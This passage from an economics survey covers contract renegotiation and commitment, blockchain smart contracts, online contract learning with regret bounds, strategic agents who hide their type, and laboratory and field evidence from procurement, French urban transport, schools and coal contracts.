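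Doval and Skreta (2024), in *Optimal Mechanism for the Sale of a Durable Good*, reach the opposite conclusion for a seller who chooses a new mechanism in every period. With two buyer values and no last period, she can do no better than post prices, so the Coase conjecture holds. The contract therefore has to carry the buyer's message into later periods, as well as allow private communication within a single period.

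Even the longer-lived contracts typically leave the seller short of full commitment. Attar and colleagues attribute the difference to who can end the old contract. If the seller can withdraw it alone, her new offer removes it, and the buyer can no longer use it to punish her. If renegotiation requires mutual consent, the buyer still has the old contract available while he considers the new one.

### Running the contract on a blockchain

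Someone has to receive the agent's secret report, toss the coin and publish both at the right time. Attar and colleagues provide working code for a smart contract meant to do this in their numerical example. They describe it as a minimal proof of concept, and it leaves several practical problems unsolved.

Everything on a public blockchain is visible, so the program cannot show the toss to the agent alone. Attar and colleagues instead let the agent choose between two ways of reporting an offer. With one, heads raises his wages and tails lowers them, and the other does the reverse. The principal sees the toss but doesn't know which result raises the agent's wages.

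His report still has to stay secret. He combines it with a random seed that only he knows and records a scrambled version called a hash. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but he can later publish the report and the seed, and anyone can check that they match it. This also lets him prove to the principal what he reported. She could offer a flat 145 to an agent who gives her the seed and shows that he reported no offer. He would gain by agreeing, and she would pay less than 147. Attar and colleagues acknowledge that an offer tied to the report defeats the mechanism. Ruling out such offers requires a way to stop the agent from proving what he reported even when he wants to, which a hash does not provide.

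Nobody can edit the code, but the parties can also renegotiate by emptying the account from which it pays. The sample code doesn't lock up any money to prevent this. Attar and colleagues explain that the principal would have to lock up enough at the start to cover every possible payment, including those that should never occur. In the example, she would have to set aside 225 for the whole length of the contract, although she expects to pay 147. They expect tying up so much capital to be prohibitively expensive in most cases.

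The program also cannot observe output. In the sample code, the principal reports it, and she would save 88 by reporting a good result as bad. Only a court that can verify the output and punish a false report will deter her from lying, so the smart contract does not replace the court. A court would also have to stop an agent who accepted a new contract from collecting under the old one, because the code does not check whether he has accepted an offer.

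The sample code also differs from the theory in when it tosses the coin. The code does so only when the principal reports the output, but in the theory, the agent learns the result of the toss before he answers her offer and before anyone knows the output. The code bases the toss on whether a time stamp is odd or even, which Attar and colleagues call a placeholder for a proper source of randomness.

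Many smart contracts let authorised people pause or replace the code, which makes renegotiation possible again. Developers can require several signatures for a change, or a waiting period before it takes effect. A waiting period gives users time to leave if they object, but it delays urgent repairs.

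## Principals who learn by trial, without a prior over types

So far the principal has nearly always known how likely each type is, and her contracts depend on that knowledge. Suppose she offers the usual menu of 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16, but only a fifth of agents are low-cost. She earns 17.6 per round, and would have earned 18.5 if she had ordered 5.5 units from the high-cost type instead of 4. In online contract design, computer scientists study a principal who starts without a prior. She posts a contract each round, sees the outcome and adjusts her next offer.

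### Regret

Without a prior, the principal cannot calculate the expected payoff of a contract. Computer scientists instead judge her method by its regret, which is how much less she earns than she would have earned from the best fixed contract in hindsight. Over T rounds, it is

R = max over p of [u₁(p) + … + u_T(p)] − [u₁(p₁) + … + u_T(p_T)].

Here pₜ is the contract the principal posts in round t, and uₜ(p) is what she would earn from that round's agent under contract p. If results depend partly on chance, theorists use expected values.

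Suppose the principal meets 100 new suppliers, one per round, of whom 70 are low-cost, and considers only two offers. Everyone accepts 6 units for 24, which earns her 18. Only low-cost suppliers accept 8 units for 16, which earns her 32 from each of them, or 22.4 on average. If she tries each offer for 10 rounds and then uses the better one, she can expect to lose 4.4 in each round she tests the 6-unit offer, so the test gives her an expected regret of 44. But there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer of the 10 suppliers in her test accept the 8-unit offer. She then chooses the wrong offer and loses about 4.4 in each of the remaining 80 rounds. A longer test would reduce this risk but require more rounds on the 6-unit offer.

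A method has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like T^(2/3), the average loss is about 0.1 after a thousand rounds and 0.01 after a million. These rates describe the worst case and leave out constant factors.

### New or short-sighted agents

An agent who will never return has no reason to mislead the principal, and neither does a returning agent who thinks only about the current round, so their choices reflect their true preferences. A single menu can reveal a short-sighted agent's type. For example, if he accepts a payment of 24 for 8 units, the principal can offer him 16 for the same 8 units from then on.

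Much of the research concerns hidden effort, where the principal can base pay only on an outcome, such as a quality grade. Learning is hard because a tiny change in pay can switch the agent from shirking to working, so two nearly identical contracts can earn very different profits.

The simplest approach is a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the outcome's value. According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), the best possible regret with linear contracts is about T^(2/3) over T rounds. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, apply linear contracts to AI agents whose choice of language model and computing budget is hidden from the principal. In their experiments, the principal and the agent both learned by trial and ended up close to the contract and response that the theory predicts.

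If the principal can set a separate payment for each outcome, she can design a better contract but has more to learn. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, prove that with m possible outcomes, the best achievable regret over T rounds is about T^(m/(m+1)). They assume that payments lie between 0 and 1, that each round's agent is drawn independently from the same population, and that he does what is best for him in that round. The principal does not need to know the agent's possible actions, what they cost him or how they affect the outcome.

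The rate comes from a trade-off in how finely the principal searches. Raising every payment by the same amount does not change the agent's incentives, so with m outcomes she has to learn only m − 1 differences between payments. A grid of possible differences with spacing ε has about (1/ε)^(m−1) points. A coarse grid misses the best contract, and she loses about εT over T rounds, while a fine grid takes longer to test. With two outcomes and a million rounds, the best spacing is about 0.01. She then tests about 100 points, and loses about 10,000 from testing them and another 10,000 from missing the best contract.

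Ai and colleagues use a grid that covers combinations of payments and the outcome probabilities they produce. Profit changes smoothly along this grid. An ordinary grid of payments would not work, because profit can jump between neighbouring points. Their approach uses the fact that raising the payment for one outcome never makes that outcome less likely.

The table gives the average loss per round, ignoring constants and logarithms, if the best outcome is worth 1 to the principal.

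| Setting | Regret | Loss per round after 1,000 rounds | Loss per round after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | T^(2/3) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Two outcomes, earlier guarantee | T^(4/5) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Five outcomes | T^(5/6) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Five outcomes, earlier guarantee | T^(10/11) | 0.53 | 0.28 |

A company that grades its suppliers more finely can therefore write better contracts, but may take much longer to find a good one.

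The number of outcomes stops mattering if the agent has only two actions, working and shirking. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, assume that the principal knows how each action affects the outcome, but not the agent's cost per unit of effort. His choice depends only on how much more he expects to earn by working. If work succeeds 80% of the time and shirking 50%, a bonus of 1 for success makes this gap 0.3, so he works if his effort costs at most 0.3. The principal can therefore search over gap sizes, using the cheapest contract that produces each one. Her regret is about T^(2/3), even if the types arrive in the worst possible order.

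When the agent has the same unknown type in every round, Poiani and colleagues reduce total regret over T rounds to about √T, which averages 0.001 per round over a million rounds. The principal posts a contract that would persuade only agents below a certain cost to work, repeats it until she can tell from the outcomes whether the agent is working, and then halves the range of possible costs. Once the range is small enough, she settles on one contract and adds a little extra pay, because an agent whose cost is even slightly above her estimate would otherwise shirk. If her estimate could be wrong by 0.0001, giving him an extra 1% of what she would have kept costs her at most about 0.02 per round.

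This guarantee requires the agent to ignore the future. An agent who thought ahead could shirk during the tests to make his costs look higher.

### When the same agent returns

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) show that ordinary regret can be misleading when a far-sighted agent returns. In their example, a website repeatedly sells advertising space to the same buyer. If the buyer rejects every price above some low level, the seller learns to charge that low price. It looks like the best price in hindsight because he rejected every higher one, so her regret is small even though he has fooled her.

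The same can happen in the running example. Suppose the principal offers a low-cost agent 16 for 8 units in each of the first 10 rounds. He refuses each time, so she offers 24 for 6 units in the other 90 rounds and earns 1,620. The 6-unit offer would have earned her 1,800 over all 100 rounds, so her ordinary regret is only 180. But an agent who did not think ahead would have accepted the 8-unit offer every time and earned her 3,200.

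Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as the amount by which the principal's payoff falls short of what the best fixed contract would earn from an agent who does not try to mislead her. In this example, strategic regret is 1,580. The agent refuses 10 offers that would have earned him nothing, which gains him 12 in each of the other 90 rounds.

No method can keep strategic regret low if the agent (the buyer) is as patient as the principal (the seller). The buyer's horizon H is the sum of his discount factors over all rounds. It is about 10 if he discounts each round by a factor of 0.9, about 100 if the factor is 0.99, and equal to the number of rounds, T, if he does not discount. Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm, there is a buyer who values the good between 0 and 1 and causes the seller regret of at least H/12. Without discounting, her loss therefore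 grows in proportion to T.

Their proof turns the repeated sale into a single one. The seller asks the buyer for his value, works out how a buyer with that value would respond to her algorithm, and applies the terms of one round, chosen at random with more weight on earlier rounds. The buyer has no reason to lie, because he could already have acted as if he had the false value in the repeated sale. But the seller cannot extract nearly the full value from every type of buyer in a single sale, so her algorithm cannot do so in the repeated sale either.

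The guarantees therefore require the agent to be less patient than the principal. Amin and colleagues consider this realistic for online advertising, where reaching someone who has just looked at a product is worth much more today than next month. In their simplest algorithm, the seller starts at the highest price and lowers it slightly after each refusal, without needing to know the buyer's discount factor. With 10,000 rounds, each cut is about 1%, so an impatient buyer soon has too little to gain from waiting. If his value never changes, her regret is at most about H√T. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that a broad family of price-cutting methods, including this one, cannot do better than √T, and gives a different algorithm that comes close to the lower limit.

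Menus improve on posted prices. Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, uses them to achieve regret proportional to H, which does not grow with the number of rounds if the discount factor is fixed. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value is between 0.6 and 0.8. If she charges 0.7 and he refuses, she loses the sale. She could instead offer him a choice between the whole good for 0.62 and 80% of it for 0.48. He prefers the whole good only if his value is above 0.7, so she learns just as much from his choice, and she gets at most 0.22 less than his full value. This loss shrinks as the range of possible values narrows. Zuo assumes that the buyer's value is fixed, that the seller knows his discount factor and that she does not discount the future.

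*Learning to Design Information* (2026) finds that regret must also grow at least in proportion to H when the principal influences the agent by choosing what information to give him, without knowing what he already believes.

### Reacting slowly

An impatient agent gains little by misleading a principal who is slow to act on what she sees. Suppose she offers to buy 8 units for 25 or 4 units for 16 in each round. A low-cost agent earns 9 from the larger order and 8 from the smaller one, so hiding his type costs him 1. After a delay, the principal will change her offer based only on his first choice, to 8 units for 16 if he chose the larger order or 6 units for 24 if he chose the smaller one.

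If the low-cost agent hides, he gains 12 in every round after the delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no fixed end to the relationship, a delay of D rounds makes these gains worth 120 × 0.9^D to him in the first round. He chooses honestly if D is at least 46, because the gains are then worth less than 1. If his discount factor is 0.99, the principal has to wait 706 rounds.

With a delay of 46 rounds, the principal averages 19.5 per round over the first 46 rounds and earns 25 per round afterwards. Over 1,000 rounds she averages about 24.7, compared with 20 under the full-commitment contract for an agent as patient as she is. She does better here because the agent places almost no value on the rent he gives up later.

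*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a delay of H × ln(H/ε) rounds ensures that the agent never gives up more than ε in the current round to influence later ones. For a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds. The agent may still mislead the principal when he loses less than ε by doing so, so she also needs a learning method that tolerates small errors.

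Running D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation is the simplest way to add a delay, but it can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues instead have the principal plan a varied batch of tests in advance and study the results together. For a seller who does not know the demand for her good, this keeps regret to about √T + H. Their main results require the principal to know the agent's discount factor. For pricing and one class of security problems, they give versions that try longer and longer delays, but these have higher regret.

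Both methods apply to fairly simple interactions. In *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025), the agent has a new private type each round and also takes a hidden action. At the start, the principal doesn't know either side's payoffs, the probabilities of the types or the agent's discount factor. Each round, she announces how she will respond to each type he might report, and then he reports a type.

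Wu and colleagues again use delays to make the agent behave almost as if only the current round mattered. The principal then learns his preferences from his reports under different rules. Because her estimates are uncertain, she chooses rules under which honest reporting would still be his best choice if those estimates were slightly off. Her regret over T rounds grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires a finite number of types and actions, a single best action for the agent in each situation, and an agent who discounts the future while the principal does not. The agent's type is also drawn afresh each round, so he has no permanent cost advantage to hide.

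### Competing agents

A principal who can choose among several agents may not need to slow down. In *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024) give the example of a college endowment that hires one of several fund managers each round. The endowment offers every manager the same contract throughout and uses past results only to decide whom to hire, with a rule under which a better result never reduces a manager's chance of being hired again. Good performance therefore brings more work on the same terms, which, unlike the ratchet effect, gives managers a reason to try harder.

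Collina and colleagues prove that the endowment does almost as well as if it had guaranteed the best manager a contract for all T rounds. The result holds for any pattern of market conditions, even if the managers are wrong about them. They assume that extra effort is increasingly costly and that pay rises with results, but no faster than in proportion. They also assume that the managers are in an equilibrium where they respond to past market conditions but not to one another's past actions. They show that such an equilibrium always exists, but other equilibria, including collusive ones, may exist.

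A linear contract might give managers 10% of their gains relative to an index fund, but then they would have to pay the endowment after a bad round. A second version of the scheme avoids this by keeping a running account for each manager and settling it at the end, when the endowment forgives any debt. Forgiving debts could encourage managers to take less care, so the endowment needs a stricter hiring rule. This rule must also guarantee that the endowment could not have gained much by replacing any one manager with the index fund in all the rounds when it hired him. No manager then ends up far in debt, so the forgiveness hardly affects incentives.

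### Agents with mistaken beliefs

Sometimes the principal has to learn the agent's beliefs rather than his costs. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026), she knows his costs and how his actions affect the outcome, but he may be wrong about those effects. Suppose a job costs him 4.5 and succeeds half the time, but he thinks it succeeds 90% of the time. He will accept a payment of 5 for success because he expects to receive 4.5 on average, but she will pay only 2.5 on average.

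The principal starts with a finite list of beliefs the agent might hold and gives each the same probability, so this method does use a prior, but over beliefs instead of costs. In each episode she picks one belief at random according to its current probability, offers the contract that would be best for her if the agent held that belief, and updates the probabilities after seeing what he does. Yılmaz and colleagues assume that he keeps his mistaken beliefs and does not try to influence what she learns. They test the approach in simulations. In 20 small random examples where she already knew his beliefs, when those beliefs were wrong she promised more but paid less and earned more than when they were right.

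### Why learning still requires commitment

A principal who learns by trial changes the terms by her own rule, without the agent's consent. The agent can refuse an offer or leave, but he cannot insist on the old contract as he could under renegotiation. An agent who reveals low costs therefore loses his rent as soon as the principal's rule lowers the price.

The guarantees for far-sighted agents therefore hold only if the principal announces her rule in advance and follows it. In the example with the 46-round delay, she knows the agent's type after the first round but must keep paying a low-cost agent 25 for an order he would fill for 16. If he expects her to cut the payment early, he will hide his type, as he would under short-term contracts. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that a third party could enforce the delay by withholding information about the agent's choices from the principal.

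Renegotiation would undermine the delay too. After the first round, the principal and a high-cost agent could agree to move to the 6-unit order at once. A low-cost agent who had posed as high-cost would then earn 12 instead of 9 in each of the next 45 rounds, which would more than make up for the 1 he gave up.

Zuo makes the connection with contract theory exact for a single buyer whose value never changes and who can leave at any time. The most a seller can earn with a learning algorithm that uses menus equals the most she can earn with a mechanism in which the buyer reports his value once and she commits to terms for every later round. If the two sides are equally patient, the optimal mechanism of this kind repeats the best one-round terms forever, as Baron and Besanko found for regulators.

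## Evidence from laboratories and markets

To find out whether agents hide low costs, a researcher has to know their actual costs, and she usually knows less about them than the employer does. Laboratory experimenters solve this problem by assigning each subject a type. Market data come from contracts with far more money at stake, but researchers have to infer the types from the same choices that the theory is supposed to explain.

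### Hiding ability in the laboratory

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, tested the ratchet effect on students and experienced managers in China. Subjects played planners and firms over two periods, and each firm had high or low productivity.

Many high-productivity firms copied low-productivity ones, as the theory predicts, but play moved towards pooling only gradually and never fully reached it. When the experimenters multiplied the stakes by five, subjects behaved more strategically from the start. Managers also behaved more strategically when the instructions referred to planners and factories instead of using neutral terms, while students hardly reacted to the wording. The equilibrium therefore seems to describe people familiar with the situation better than beginners.

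An earlier experiment by Chaudhuri (1998) found little sign of the ratchet effect. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, explain that most of Chaudhuri's agents revealed their productivity in the first period, but that the principals seldom raised the quota in response to high output. The agents therefore had little reason to hide their productivity, so their openness is weak evidence against the theory.

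Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) studied a worker who chose high or low output and a firm that then chose how much to charge him for the job. Withers (2018), in *Essays in Information Economics*, reports that with one firm and one worker, about 60% of high-ability subjects hid their ability by choosing low output in the first period. Competition nearly eliminated this, whether firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. When workers compete for jobs, one who hides his ability may lose the job to someone who does not. A field study that finds no hiding in a competitive labor market is therefore consistent with the theory.

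### Real work

In these experiments, subjects chose an output level. Cardella and Depew instead had participants at Texas Tech University do a task for a piece rate over two work periods. One group worked for a fixed rate throughout, which showed how much people could produce when they had no reason to hold back. In a second group, anyone who produced too much in the first period faced a lower rate in the second. This group produced significantly less in the first period than the fixed-rate group.

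In a third version, the rate depended on the output of a whole group, and workers hardly held back. Suppose that each worker can make 100 pieces per period at 10 cents each, and the rate falls to 5 cents if first-period output exceeds 80. A worker whose rate depends only on his own output earns $18 over the two periods if he stops at 80, and $15 if he works at full speed. If the rate instead depends on the average output of a group of five, and the other four work at full speed, he would have to make nothing in the first period to save the rate, and he would earn only $10.

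When Cardella and Depew let the groups talk before starting, output restriction returned. This fits the older workplace studies, in which workers pressured colleagues who produced too much.

The experiment also found that workers who had restricted their output were less productive later, probably because they had practised less. Most of the theory leaves out this loss of productivity. In a model with fixed types, an agent who stops hiding his type immediately becomes as productive as he would have been if he had never hidden it.

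Withers observes that in a well-known model by Laffont and Tirole, a low-cost firm makes the efficient effort in both rounds unless it cares enough about the second. Withers shows that if costs are noisy, the firm's effort instead rises from the first round to the second, which matches accounts of workers who hold back somewhat at first. But practice also raises output over time, so a researcher cannot conclude from rising output that workers were hiding their ability earlier. Cardella and Depew's fixed-rate group helps separate the two explanations because its members had the same opportunity to practise but no reason to hide their ability.

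The workers knew what would happen if they produced too much, so the experiment tests how agents respond to a threatened cut, but not whether a principal would learn their types and make the cut. It also compares averages across groups, because nobody knows how much a particular worker in the second group could have produced.

Bellemare and Shearer (2015) studied a similar question with workers doing their usual job at a tree-planting firm. According to Cardella and Depew's summary, planters could get a higher piece rate later if their productivity was low enough during a trial period, and they planted less in that period than in a control period.

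### A binding price and a new offer

Fugger, Gretschko and Pollrich (2019), in *Sequential Procurement with Limited Commitment*, compared a binding price with one that the buyer could change after learning about the supplier. Two suppliers competed for a contract, and the winner also got a second contract of the same size. Each supplier's cost per contract was equally likely to be 0 or 11 units of experimental currency and was the same for both contracts. Subjects chose whether to bid 0, 6 or 11 if their cost was low. A computer bid 11 for high-cost suppliers and played the buyer.

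There were three versions:

- The lowest bid set the price for both contracts.
- The lowest bid set the price for the first contract. The buyer then made a new offer for the second, at the lowest price the winner was certain to accept.
- The lowest bidder won, but the losing bid set the price for the first contract. The buyer saw only that price before making her new offer for the second.

In the second version, a low-cost supplier who wins with a bid of 6 reveals his type, because a high-cost supplier would have bid 11. The buyer then offers him 0 for the second contract, so he earns 6 in total. If he wins with a bid of 11, he earns 11 twice. A bid of 11 is less likely to win, but it gives him a higher expected profit whatever the other supplier does. When the buyer must pay the winning price for both contracts, bidding 6 is the better choice and earns him 12 if he wins.

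In the third version, a low-cost supplier can safely bid 0. If his rival has high costs, the price is 11, and the buyer has to offer 11 again because she cannot tell whether the winner's costs are high or low.

The table shows what the buyer would pay for both contracts if suppliers followed the theory, what she paid on average, and what the researchers estimate she paid by the last round.

| Version | Theory | Average over 30 rounds | Last round |
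|---|---|---|---|
| Binding price | 14.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| New offer after seeing the winning bid | 22 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| New offer after seeing only the losing bid | 16.5 | 18.1 | 17.7 |

In the second version, the buyer's freedom to make a new offer raised her costs, because many low-cost suppliers hid their type. The effect was smaller than the theory predicts, but it grew as suppliers gained experience. If low-cost suppliers had gone on bidding 6, her costs would have fallen from 14.5 to 10. Pooling also wastes resources, because a high-cost supplier wins half the time when he ties with a low-cost one.

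Hiding the winning bid reduced pooling sharply. It saved the buyer money only once suppliers were experienced, partly because many did not bid as low as the theory predicts. A later theoretical paper, *Information design in sequential procurement* (Fugger, Gretschko and Pollrich, 2022), shows that a buyer who controls what she learns in this way can do as well as one with full commitment.

The experiment involved 144 people, 48 in each version, in separate groups of eight. Fugger and colleagues call the second offer renegotiation, but the supplier has no right to keep the original price for the second contract. In this report's terms, they compare full commitment with short-term contracting, so the results do not show how well renegotiation by mutual consent would work.

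The computerised buyer also removes any concern for fairness. A human buyer might hesitate to make an offer that leaves the supplier nothing, and a human supplier might refuse it. *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026) finds that reciprocity and a concern for equality of opportunity can explain behaviour in a bargaining experiment.

Fugger and colleagues also surveyed 70 procurement consultants at one company, about half of whom replied. The median consultant put the chance that the parties would renegotiate an initial price at 50%. The median initial price agreement lasted 24 months, about a fifth of the life of a typical car-industry project. The survey suggests that buyers often reopen prices but does not show whether they do so because they have learned the supplier's costs.

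### French urban transport

Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort (2012), in *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation*, estimate what full commitment would be worth in French urban transport. Each local authority hires a single operator to run its buses and other services, and pays it a subsidy because fares cover only about half of operating costs. The authority uses one of two kinds of contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the operator gets a set amount and keeps whatever it saves. Under a cost-plus contract, the authority reimburses the operator's costs, so the operator has no reason to reduce them.

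The operator knows much more than the authority about how many buses a network needs, how much fuel they should use and how traffic affects costs. A 1993 law requires authorities to put the service out to tender every five years, but usually only the existing operator bids. Gagnepain and colleagues therefore treat each new contract as a renegotiation of the old relationship.

Their data cover 49 networks from 1987 to 2001, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille. All have private operators and serve areas with more than 100,000 inhabitants. There are 136 contracts, which typically last five or six years, and about 55.5% of the observations are fixed-price. The type of contract changed 20 times, and 17 of those changes were from cost-plus to fixed-price. Only two new operators appeared during the period.

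Authorities paid operators about 41% more under a fixed-price contract that followed a cost-plus contract than under one in an unbroken run of fixed-price contracts, after controlling for the size of the fleet and network, the authority's politics and lasting differences between firms. In the model, an authority with full commitment would offer the same terms in every period, so no operator would switch and payments would not rise.

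### How hidden costs could produce the pattern

The model has two periods and a continuous range of operator costs. Suppose costs before any savings are spread evenly between €10 million and €20 million per period. Managers can cut costs by €6 million through effort that is as unpleasant to them as losing €3 million. The two periods count equally, and the authority cares only about what it pays. Its best offers are then as follows.

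| Operator's cost before savings | Full commitment | Renegotiation possible |
|---|---|---|
| €10–11.5 million | Fixed price of €10 million in both periods | Fixed price of €10 million in both periods |
| €11.5–13 million | Fixed price of €10 million in both periods | Cost-plus, then a fixed price of €11.5 million |
| €13–14.5 million | Cost-plus in both periods | Cost-plus, then a fixed price of €11.5 million |
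| Above €14.5 million | Cost-plus in both periods | Cost-plus in both periods |

An operator with a cost of €12 million could take the fixed price at once and gain €1 million in each period. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first period but €2.5 million in the second. It therefore starts on cost-plus and makes no savings in the first period.

The authority would prefer to rule out the higher payment in advance, but it cannot, for the same reason the principal in the running example cannot hold a high-cost agent to 4 units. The authority raises the price until the savings from attracting one more operator no longer cover the extra profit the higher price gives the others.

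### Estimating the value of commitment

The data show which contract each operator chose, but not the terms it turned down, its true costs or the authority's aims. Gagnepain and colleagues estimate these in three steps:

1. They predict the missing payments. For an operator that took a fixed price from the start, for example, they use other networks to predict what it would have received by waiting. The prediction depends on the fleet, the network, labor's share of costs, the authority's politics and the company that owns the operator.
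2. They look for the distribution of costs and the value of effort that best explain why some operators chose a fixed price at once, some later and some never.
3. They calculate how much weight the authority must place on operators' profits for it to stop raising the later payment where it did. This uses the condition that the contract is renegotiation-proof.

The average cost before savings is estimated at €14–15 million. The second period has about 1.4 to 3 times the weight of the first. Right-wing authorities place some weight on operators' profits, while left-wing authorities place none.

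Gagnepain and colleagues use these estimates to calculate the payments that an authority with full commitment would choose. Their sample is 114 contract-years from right-wing authorities whose operators had fixed-price contracts throughout. Payments to the average operator would rise by €6.1 million. Taxpayers would lose about €8 million, because the researchers assume that raising a euro in taxes costs the economy an extra 30 cents. Operators would gain €8.2 million, which could explain why they lobby for longer contracts.

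If a euro of profit counts as much as a euro of cost to taxpayers, the net gain from full commitment is only about €0.2 million. On these figures, society gains only if a euro of profit counts for at least 98 cents of taxpayers' money. So full commitment would mostly move money from taxpayers to operators.

### How far to trust the estimate

The direction of the transfer is surprising. In the table above, operators earn an average of about €1.1 million over the two periods with renegotiation, compared with €0.9 million under full commitment. The low-cost agent in the running example also gains from renegotiation. The French estimates show the opposite, possibly because the payments under renegotiation come largely from the data, while those under full commitment come from a formula. If the model fits the data imperfectly, the error could appear as a gain for one side.

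The percentages also raise doubts about the size of the effects. Gagnepain and colleagues report that operators' profits rise by 11.5% and the cost to taxpayers by 22.4%. This implies that the average operator already makes a profit of about €71 million on payments of about €27 million, which would require negative costs. The estimates are therefore better evidence that commitment matters than of exactly how much it is worth or who benefits.

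The model also assumes that the authority learns only from the operator's choice of contract. An operator on a cost-plus contract makes no effort to save, so its accounts would reveal its true cost. An authority that used them could offer a fixed price that left the operator almost no profit. Local authorities do often lack the expertise to judge costs, but Gagnepain and colleagues describe the assumption as a simplification, and operators would behave quite differently without it.

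The data do not support two other explanations for the payments. If operators gained bargaining power over time, each successive fixed-price contract after a cost-plus contract should pay more than the last, but payments show no such trend. If authorities were limited to short-term contracts, they would cut payments to operators that had revealed low costs, but payments to these operators stay level.

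Gagnepain and colleagues also simulate this second case. For the average network, renegotiation lowers welfare by €0.53 million relative to full commitment, and short-term contracts lower it by €1.26 million. This ranking matches the theory, but they had to change the estimated weight of the two periods to run the simulation, so they treat the figures as an illustration.

The model explains operators' choices better than a standard statistical model that uses the same kinds of operator characteristics. This shows that its structure is useful but does not rule out other economic explanations. The model also omits investment and competition, even though longer contracts might encourage operators to invest and might also keep rivals out. Operators began moving between networks after 2001, so the estimates may not apply to later contracts.

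### School targets, farm tenancies and car insurance

Macartney (2016) looked for the ratchet effect in North Carolina's schools. As Withers explains, teachers there earned a bonus if their school's average test score beat a target, and a higher average in one year raised the target for the next. Macartney compared schools with different mixes of grades and concluded that teachers put less effort into raising scores because higher scores would raise future targets.

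This evidence comes from real jobs, but the study infers effort from pupils' results, which also depend on the pupils. The comparison is convincing only if schools with different grades would otherwise have had similar trends in scores. The target followed a fixed formula, as in Weitzman's model of Soviet planning, so teachers had a reason to hold back even if nobody was trying to learn how able they were. The study therefore does not test how a principal updates her beliefs.

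Allen and Lueck (1999) found little evidence of the ratchet effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers, which may mean the effect is unimportant in modern farming. But Cardella and Depew point out that the study treats the matching of landowners and tenants as unrelated to the contract. If landowners who are known to raise their demands attract different tenants, a comparison of contracts could miss the effect.

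Dionne and Doherty (1994) studied car insurance in California and, according to Gagnepain and colleagues, suggested that insurers may use long-term contracts to improve efficiency and attract low-risk drivers. One would expect this if good drivers value a promise that the insurer will not use what it learns against them. However, insurers also learn from accidents, which drivers do not choose, so a driver who has had no accidents may get better terms without having revealed anything through his choice of contract.

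### Coal contracts and an outside shock

Parties may also renegotiate when neither has learned anything about the other. In 1990, amendments to the US Clean Air Act limited the sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit. Sarosdy (1993) explains in *May Acid Rain Legislation Excuse Performance Obligations Under Coal Contracts?* that 111 plants had to make large cuts by January 1995, and all utilities had to make further cuts by 2000. Many utilities had long-term contracts for coal that they might be unable to burn unless they modified their plants or bought emission allowances.

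Kosnik and Lange (2011), in *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, examined which coal contracts the parties changed, using a federal survey of coal deliveries to privately owned utilities between 1979 and 1999. They hypothesized that the parties to a rigid contract have to rewrite it after a shock, while a flexible contract can absorb the shock without being rewritten.

The results mostly support this. Parties were more likely to renegotiate if the contract required the utility to buy a larger minimum quantity or had more years left. For plants affected by the law, they were also more likely to renegotiate if the contract allowed high-sulfur coal.

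The number of years left on a contract does not help identify the cause, because a longer remaining term makes any improvement more valuable, including one based on learning an agent's type. The sulfur result is more informative, because a high sulfur limit had suited both sides before the law changed and then became a problem specifically for the plants that had to cut emissions. This points to the law as the cause. It also shows that flexibility has to benefit the right party, since a wide range of permitted sulfur left the mine free to deliver coal that the utility could no longer easily use.

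Kosnik and Lange cite work by Joskow showing that most mines and utilities kept to their contracts when coal prices fell after 1982. When a mine and a utility did renegotiate, the utility often got a lower price and the mine a larger guaranteed order. Such an exchange can benefit both sides even if neither has hidden costs.

They also report that a study of transport and water concessions in Latin America, by Guasch and colleagues, found that contracts with more flexible prices were less likely to be renegotiated. This again suggests that parties often reopen contracts to fill gaps.

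### Telling the explanations apart

In the running example, suppose a researcher sees a supplier's order rise from 4 units to 6. The principal may have learned that the supplier's costs are high and offered him a more efficient order. But the order would also rise to 6 if she had learned nothing and each unit had become worth 2 more to her. Her best one-round menu would then contain orders of 10 and 6 instead of 8 and 4.

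The researcher can separate the two explanations by looking at suppliers who chose the larger order. These suppliers still deliver 8 units if the principal has learned about types, but 10 if demand has risen. A researcher who looked only at the contracts with small orders would miss the difference.

Other explanations also make different predictions about who gets new terms and when.

| Reason for the new terms | Who gets them | Useful evidence |
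|---|---|---|
| Learning about types | Agents whose earlier choices suggested high costs | Low-cost agents imitate high-cost ones beforehand |
| Outside shock | Agents affected by the shock, whatever they chose earlier | Terms change soon after the shock, even for agents whose costs are public |
| Gap in the contract | Parties whose contract does not cover an event | Similar contracts that cover the event stay in force |
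| Political pressure | Firms that deal with the same authority | Terms change after elections or lobbying, without new information about costs |

In the French data, local government changed hands 22 times, and Gagnepain and colleagues acknowledge that a newly elected government may change the type of contract. Right-wing authorities also preferred fixed prices. The regression controls for the authority's politics, but it does not show whether a particular switch followed an election or something the authority had learned. Comparing switches with and without a change of government would help, though with only 20 switches the comparison could not be very precise.

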